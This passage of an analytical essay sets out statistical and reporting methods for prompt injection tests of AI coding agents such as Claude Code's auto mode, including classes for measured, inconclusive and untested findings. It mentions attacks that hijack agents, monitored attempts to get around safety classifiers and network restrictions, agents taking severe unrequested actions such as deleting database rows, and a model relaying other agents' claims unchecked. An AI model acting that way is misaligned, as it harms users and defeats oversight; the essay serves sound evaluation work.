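When both versions have clean results, the old result adds nothing to this comparison. The increase can't be larger than the new version's own rate, so 720 clean independent attempts on the new version support a margin of 0.42 percentage points regardless of the old result. Attacks that sometimes succeed are more useful for detecting a change, so a tester should keep some.

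Margins can also add up. Ten updates could each pass a test that allows a margin of half a point and together raise the success rate by almost five points. Comparing every new version with the same reference prevents this.

### Giving old tests a discount

A developer with 720 clean tests of the old version and only 100 of the new one might not want to throw the 720 away. One solution is to count each old test as a fraction of a new one. At a weight of 0.1, the 720 count as 72. Statisticians call this a power prior. With a uniform prior before any testing, and if all *n* attempts on the new version fail as well, the ceiling is

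1 − 0.05^(1 / (1 + weight × 720 + n))

| Weight given to the 720 old tests | They count as | 95% ceiling with 100 clean new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 72 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 360 | 0.65% |
| 1 | 720 | 0.36% |

The weight given to the earlier version's results affects the ceiling more than the new tests do. If no attack succeeded against either version, the results can't show what the weight should be, because the two versions look alike even if their true success rates differ. A hierarchical model of many past updates could estimate the weight, provided that attacks had succeeded against some of the versions. Otherwise the developer has to choose a weight before seeing the results and publish the resulting ceiling alongside the ceiling for a weight of zero. The drop from 31.5% to 3.70% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 was an improvement, but it suggests that consecutive versions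 can differ too much to justify a weight near 1.

A fixed discount also treats every update alike, although some may not affect the model's resistance to attack and others may severely weaken it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an update changed nothing relevant, and a 10% chance that it made every attack success rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible. Before any new tests, the 95% ceiling on the success rate is about 50%, because half of that 10% chance falls on rates above 50%. After 100 tests with no successful attack, the ceiling falls to 0.37%, because an update that made all rates equally plausible would almost certainly have let at least one attack through.

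A smaller change is harder to rule out. If there were instead a 10% chance that the update had raised the success rate to 1%, those 100 clean tests would lower that probability only to 4.4%. A short retest is therefore a good way to detect an update that breaks a safeguard completely, but a much less reliable way to detect one that weakens it slightly.

Even if a model is not updated, a clean record predicts less than people tend to expect. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone with no strong prior view who has watched a system run for some period without failure should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. Likewise, after 720 clean attempts, a uniform prior gives a probability of 721/1,441, or about 50%, that the next 720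 will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini used such arguments to show that testing alone could not establish failure rates as low as those expected of flight-control software, around one failure in a billion hours.

### The European rule on similar models

European regulation lets a developer rely on evidence from an earlier model in some cases. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. It covers large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model, so prompt injection is not its main subject.

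Under certain conditions, the code allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur with the new model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and must leave a wide margin for measurement error.

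The reference model must also have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must know enough about that model's design and safeguards, which the code presumes if the model is the developer's own. A developer therefore could not normally rely on a competitor's published scores.

A model that qualifies for every relevant risk doesn't need an independent outside evaluation, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report. If the reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence casts doubt on its safety, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

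This reasoning suits risks that grow with ability, since a model that knows less chemistry is unlikely to give more help with a chemical weapon. It is much less convincing for prompt injection. In the Gray Swan competition, ability and attack success had a weak negative correlation, so less capable models were, if anything, easier to attack. A similar rule for injections would have to use attacks instead of capability benchmarks, and require the new model to resist them at least as well as the reference model.

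### When a claim should lapse

A dated claim about an old configuration stays true after an update, but it should no longer count as a claim about the current product. The developer can say in advance when the claim will lapse in this way. Under the European Commission's code, a developer's report on a model must similarly describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for safety would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if, for example, further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do, or if an incident with a similar model undermines the argument. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must update the report before putting the new version on the market.

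Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a full new evaluation for a significant change in abilities or refusals, new documentation for measurable drift, and public disclosure for a change to a component such as the system prompt or a classifier. They leave the exact thresholds open. For prompt injection, disclosure alone seems too weak a response to a change of classifier, since auto mode cut the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero. Based on the table, claims about agents seem to need stricter rules.

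| Change | Effect on the claim | What would renew it |
|---|---|---|
| A new snapshot, including one behind an old alias | Lapses | New attacks, with old tests at a stated discount |
| A different reasoning mode or effort | Lapses for the new setting | A paired retest in each kind of task |
| A new tool, data source or permission | Lapses for any harm it makes possible | New scenarios that use it |
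| Removal or replacement of a safeguard | Lapses | Attacks known to succeed without the safeguard |
| A new system prompt or host | On hold | A paired retest with a stated margin |
| A new attack that works | Holds only for attacks like those in the test | New scenarios based on the attack |

Under these rules, the Trajectory Labs result stopped applying to the current product when Anthropic next changed auto mode's classifier or the model snapshot that a customer's model name points to. A Claude Code release that changed only the colour of a menu would not affect whether the result applies, but customers can't always tell which kind of release they have.

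A claim also needs an expiry date, because a hosted model can change without notice. At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues observed, a hosted model has about a 19% chance of at least one detectable change within 90 days, and about 35% within six months. The European code requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, including one for models that have not changed. For an agent with access to private data, 90 days seems a more sensible limit, though a customer who can test every hour whether the model has changed could reasonably allow longer.

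## How a report should separate measured results from open concerns

Readers may see "no known problems" when a result has lapsed, a test was too short or nobody tested for a risk. Developers have no common standard for reporting these cases separately. Existing guidance covers parts of the problem, mostly for other kinds of test.

### What existing guidance requires

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that software can grade. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's three reporting practices are to analyse uncertainty,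 share details and data, and qualify claims. A qualified claim can mention an untested risk, but none of the three practices, as the Princeton researchers describe them, creates a category for untested risks. The draft also concentrates on what models can do, and the researchers urged NIST to give equal weight to how consistently models behave and how badly they fail.

NIST's *New Report*, published in February, covers statistical models for benchmark results. It explains that a score can describe either the questions in the benchmark or the wider population of similar questions, and that evaluators often don't specify which. NIST wants them to choose one, calculate the uncertainty accordingly and disclose their assumptions. For the 720 clean attempts on each Claude model, this choice determines whether the ceiling is 0.4% or could be as high as 4.1%. These methods apply to scores, so they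 don't cover risks that nobody has scored.

Two later NIST drafts cover other subjects. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) is about the real-world impact of AI systems. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) is about how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. NIST is accepting comments on the uplift draft until February 2027.

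In July 2026, ten governments and blocs, including the US, the UK and the EU, issued *Best Practice*, joint advice for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they have left out, which is a start on reporting untested risks. But it excludes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system), tests of agents and the interpretation of results. It therefore doesn't cover a prompt injection test of a coding agent, which is both red-teaming and an agent test, or a claim based on that test.

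The most detailed checklist is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), written for benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. It also leaves out red-teaming, but much of it would suit a prompt injection test. Developers must name the model version, list the active safeguards, and give a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs. If they tested only an earlier version, they must estimate how its abilities differ from the released version's to get full marks. They must also say if they didn't test important variations, such as different safeguards. This last requirement is the closest STREAM comes to a category for untested risks, but it covers only variations on a test the developer ran.

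Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full. None met the other seven, which included stating what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusions. All three reports predate STREAM, so current practice may be better.

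Safety cases come closer to what is needed. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power use them to argue that a system is safe for a stated use. They break the main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. In some versions, they also record "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. They must either refute each defeater or list it as a remaining doubt and explain why the risk is acceptable. An untested attack can be recorded as a defeater. However, the method doesn't specify how many tests would refute one, and engineers can record only the doubts that someone thought of.

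Many medical reviewers use a scale called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished. They choose the outcomes that matter to patients in advance and keep them in the summary table even if no study measured them. A safety report could similarly give each important risk a row before testing starts and keep that row in the published table even if the risk was never tested.

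GRADE's ratings are less suitable because a rating alone doesn't show why the evidence is weak. Ten attempts without a failure on the current version and 10,000 on an old one might both be rated "low", although the first result needs more attempts and the second needs a retest on the current version. A developer should report which one is needed.

### A working classification

The six classes below are a synthesis of this guidance and the statistical methods described earlier. No standards body has adopted them.

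| Class | Minimum evidence | Wording it permits | Wording it forbids | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | A rate with its number of tests, uncertainty and conditions, precise enough for the decision it informs | "With 95% confidence, at most 1% of attacks like these succeed against version A" | "Version A is secure" | A relevant change to the product, or the discovery of a grading error |
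| Demonstrated failure | One success that someone has checked | "This attack can work against version A" | "This attack rarely works" | Enough runs to measure the rate, or a fix and a retest |
| Inconclusive test | A test that was too short, or that might not have detected a failure | "We saw no failures in 10 attempts, so the rate could be as high as 26%" | "We found no evidence of a risk" | More attempts, a better test or a checked success |
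| Inferred result | A measured result for another version, a list of the differences, and a reason to expect similar behaviour | "Version A resisted these attacks. We have not tested version B" | "Version B resists these attacks" | A test of version B |
| Untested concern | A specific route to a specific harm | "We have not tested this" | "There are no known failures" | Any test, or proof that the design closes the route |
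| Superseded result | A sound old result, and the change or newer evidence that replaced it | "In July, version A resisted these attacks" | "Our product resists these attacks" | A return to the old configuration, confirmed by a retest |

A concern is open if its tests were inconclusive or if no one has tested it. A report should list these two kinds separately, because a reader can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from a short test but not without any test.

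After an update, the result for the old version usually becomes a superseded result, and the new version gets its own entry, which starts as an inferred result. If the developer has no good reason to expect the new version to behave like the old one, for example because the update added a tool that can send money, the new entry should start as an untested concern.

People will sometimes disagree about a finding's class. Reed and colleagues found they could not avoid subjective judgement even with a detailed scoring guide. For most of the evaluations, two of them scored each criterion separately, all three discussed the differences, and they then sent their assessments to the developers for comment. A developer could classify its own findings the same way, using at least one scorer from outside the team that built the product.

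### When "no failures found" is a measurement

A clean result can be a measured result for one reader and an inconclusive test for another, because they need different ceilings. One way to choose a ceiling is to divide the number of successful attacks a company could tolerate in a year by the number of injections it expects its agent to meet:

ceiling that matters = tolerable successes / expected injections

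A company that expects 100 injections a year and could tolerate one success needs a ceiling of 1% on the success rate. If the injections resemble those in the Trajectory Labs test, 720 clean attempts support that ceiling only if the correlation between attempts at the same scenario is at most about 0.15 by the effective sample size, or about 0.3 by the less cautious beta-binomial model. A company with the same tolerance that expects 1,000 injections a year needs a ceiling of 0.1%. The 720 attempts would be inconclusive for that ceiling even if they were independent, because they are compatible with about four successes a year.

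The developer should choose the ceiling before the test. Otherwise it can calculate the ceiling the data support and then declare that this was the one that mattered. STREAM similarly requires developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability.

A long test is also inconclusive if it could not have detected the problem. Reed and colleagues give an example from virology. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test in which each question had one correct choice. The test's maker, SecureBio, later gave both models a harder version that required selecting every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have hidden a real difference because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. If the attacks in a prompt injection test succeed against another model, that helps rule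 out this kind of insensitivity.

Small groups within a larger test often produce inconclusive results that look like findings. The published results for CodeIPI, the UK AI Security Institute test for coding agents, describe injections in code comments as "nearly neutralized" on current models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed one of ten such injections and GPT-4.1 obeyed none, so the 95% ceilings on their true rates are 39% and 26%. GPT-4.1 also resisted all five injections in configuration files, for a ceiling of 45%. Better wording would be "Sonnet 4.6 obeyed one of ten injections in code comments, compared with six of ten for Sonnet 4".

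Those results may also need a new class because they date from April 9, 2026, five days before the CodeIPI team corrected the grader to also look for leaked secrets in the messages that tools return. The old grader could have missed such leaks, and 15 of the 35 injections tried to steal data. Until someone regrades the runs, the data theft results are better treated as inconclusive.

### The auto mode evidence, classified

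The table applies the classes to what was public about auto mode at the end of August 2026.

| Item | Class | Wording the evidence permits | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successes in 720 attempts on each of three Claude models | Measured result for a 1% ceiling if attempts at a scenario are only weakly correlated, inconclusive for 0.1% | "No attack in this set succeeded against these models in Claude Code v2.1.205 with auto mode on" | A new classifier or snapshot |
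| Auto mode's contribution to that result | Inconclusive test | "About two attacks succeeded without auto mode and none with it, which could be chance" | A test with attacks that often succeed without auto mode |
| Rehberger's attack | Demonstrated failure | "Three variants each worked in at least three of five runs" | About 90 runs, or a fix and a retest |
| The companies' own browser extensions | Untested concern | "This evaluation did not include them" | The same browser attacks, run through the extensions |
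| Later versions of Claude Code | Inferred result | "Version 2.1.205 resisted these attacks. We have not retested this version" | A retest |
| Auto mode in other Claude apps | Inferred result | "These figures are for Claude Code only" | A test in each app |
| Codex v0.144.5 in Auto-review mode | Superseded result | "5.83% of attempts succeeded before OpenAI updated Auto-review" | A test of the new version |

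The zero result and Rehberger's attack need separate rows, because a combined rate of 10 successes in 735 attempts would describe neither.

Anthropic itself stated most of these limits, including that the browser extensions were left out. The extensions' built-in safeguards might make them safer than Trajectory Labs' own connection to Chrome, but the extensions might also have weaknesses that the connection lacks. In the browser test in the Opus 5 system card, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. That test used Claude Cowork, so it is indirect evidence about Claude Code's extension and supports an inferred result at most.

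In October, Anthropic added a note that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. Anthropic specified in the same note that the announcement's data are for Claude Code, which is the right wording for an inferred result. By then the zero result was past the 90-day limit proposed earlier, so it would count as superseded unless Anthropic could show that nothing relevant had changed.

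### How current reports word uncertain findings

The Anthropic system card for Opus 5 puts the best score in many tables in bold and underlines the second best, with a warning in the captions that this does not take the margin of error into account. Even with the warning, the bold type can lead readers to rank models whose scores may not differ. In the coding test with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, the attacker succeeded about 45 times in 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 and about 25 times against Sonnet 5. After allowing for the clustering estimated earlier, that gap is only about one standard error. A better table would show an interval for every score and use bold only when the difference is larger than chance would easily produce.

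One table in the same card includes margins of error, so Anthropic can evidently report them. The table covers conversations in which a simulated user gradually pushes the model to help with election abuse. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 93% of the time (± 5 points) and Opus 5 91% of the time (± 4 points). The table marks Mythos 5 as the top performer even though these ranges overlap, and it gives no confidence level for the margins. The text below the table more cautiously describes Opus 5 as in line with recent models.

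In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 11 times without the injection probes and 12 times with them. The card correctly calls this difference "not distinguishable from noise", but the probes may still have had an effect. If the 2,800 attempts in each group were independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37, so the probes could have stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks or nearly doubled them. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, and including the interval next to the phrase would help readers see that.

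Developers should apply the same standard to differences that favour them. The card calls Opus 5 the most robust model on the Gray Swan benchmark because attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5. With only 28 scenarios, that difference could easily be noise too.

A footnote in the Opus 5 card handles an open concern well. In earlier cards, Anthropic reported on a bug bounty in which people attacked its latest model directly. For Opus 5, the bounty was "still being set up", and Anthropic promised to add the results later. Readers can tell that the test has not happened, so they do not mistake the missing results for a clean result. A target date would make the promise easier to check.

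Changing a verb can put a finding in the wrong class. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models, and the body of the card reports that it "saw" attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. In the summary, such attempts "occurred" in fewer than 0.01%. The first wording is safer because a monitor can miss attempts. Readers can't work out an upper limit on the true rate from either wording without knowing the number of completions and the share of attempts that the monitor catches.

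The phrase "not detected" has the same weakness. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) criticised Meta for reporting only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious people could do with Llama 3.1. Meta gave too little detail to show whether this was a measured result or an inconclusive test. Bowen and colleagues also found that most of the developers they compared published results with safeguards or without them, but not both. A developer that tests only the protected model should list the unprotected one as an untested concern, because an attacker may find a way around the safeguards.

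### Numbers and lists of concerns

Some evaluators worry that numbers draw attention away from serious risks that nobody has measured. The International Network warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. A prompt injection that makes an agent print a planted password is easy to score, but one that slowly biases its advice over several weeks is not. A report may then have ten tables about leaked passwords and one sentence about biased advice, and readers will probably judge the risks by the space they get.

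Averages can hide serious failures even in what a test does measure. The Princeton University researchers point out that a system whose rare failures are catastrophic may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly. Two agents with the same attack success rate could differ in how much harm their failures cause. When the researchers studied 14 models on customer-service tasks, they had a language model check full transcripts against a list of rules. They found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores would not have shown.

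The opposite worry is that a list of open concerns has no natural end, because anyone can add to it. A developer could publish 200 vague warnings, hide the three that matter among them, and cite the list whenever something goes wrong. Critics could also demand a new test after every clean result. A developer who reports a number at least commits to something that others can check.

Both worries are justified, but for prompt injection the first seems more serious. Attackers look for whatever the tests missed, and customers can act on a short list of missing tests. For example, a company that knows the browser extensions are untested can leave them switched off. The second worry is easier to address with a minimum standard for entries. Each concern should name a route to harm, the harm itself, and a test or design change that would settle the concern. "The model may behave unexpectedly" names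 none of these. GRADE's summary tables usually have no more than seven outcomes, and a safety report could similarly limit its main list and put the rest in an appendix.

Labels can also mislead, including the six proposed here. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, describes an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-4o. The model's written persuasion "marginally" crossed OpenAI's threshold for medium risk, and its spoken persuasion was low risk. The scorecard's single label was "Medium", which readers could easily repeat without the qualification. Readers could likewise take "measured result" as a seal of approval, so that label should always appear with the number, the conditions and the ceiling.

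Publishing an open concern can also help an attacker who had not thought of it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers remove sensitive details from a report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement. The same approach would work for open concerns. The public entry could name the harm and the affected product without explaining how to carry out the attack.

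### Ranking open concerns

A report can count severe harms separately from minor ones, starting with the severity scale that Anthropic used for real Claude Code sessions. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live company database, and a 10 to leaking a company's entire source code. Anthropic had a model apply the scale to sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different users or tasks.

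Sorting risks by severity score divided by the cost of a test would treat a 10 as exactly twice as bad as a 5, which the scale doesn't justify. It would also push severe risks that are expensive to test to the bottom of the list, where readers might miss them.

Two separate orders avoid this problem. The published list should go from the most to the least severe and ignore the cost of testing. For the testing schedule, the developer can sort concerns into bands of severity and start with the cheapest test in the highest band. The cost should include building scenarios and checking grades as well as running the model. Applied to Claude Code and Opus 5, the schedule might look like this, with severity bands that are rough judgements:

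| Open concern | Severity | Cheapest useful test | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later version of Claude Code resists injections less well | 7–10 | Rerun the 72 scenarios | 1 |
| The browser extensions have weaknesses of their own | 7–10 | Rerun the browser scenarios through the extensions | 2 |
| Other attacks like Rehberger's work | 7–10 | Build new scenarios and make 20 attempts at each | 3 |
| Skilled people can break the current model | 7–10 | Run the bug bounty | 4 |
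| The model passes on other agents' claims without checking them | 4–6 | Build scenarios with several agents | 5 |

The last concern came from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave access to internal discussions and asked to review a draft of the system card's section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 could repeat those agents' claims without checking them. Anthropic published the criticism and plans to cover such settings in future. A reviewer with access to internal evidence can find concerns that outsiders cannot, but a model made by the same developer is not independent.

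Under a strict order, one expensive test in the top band could use up the budget. A short trial can reduce that risk. If an attack would work 15% of the time, 20 attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success, which would turn an untested concern into a demonstrated failure. If all 20 fail, the ceiling on its success rate is still 14%, so the concern stays on the list as an inconclusive test. The developer can then decide whether a longer test is worth the money or whether it would be cheaper to remove the agent's access to whatever the attack could steal.
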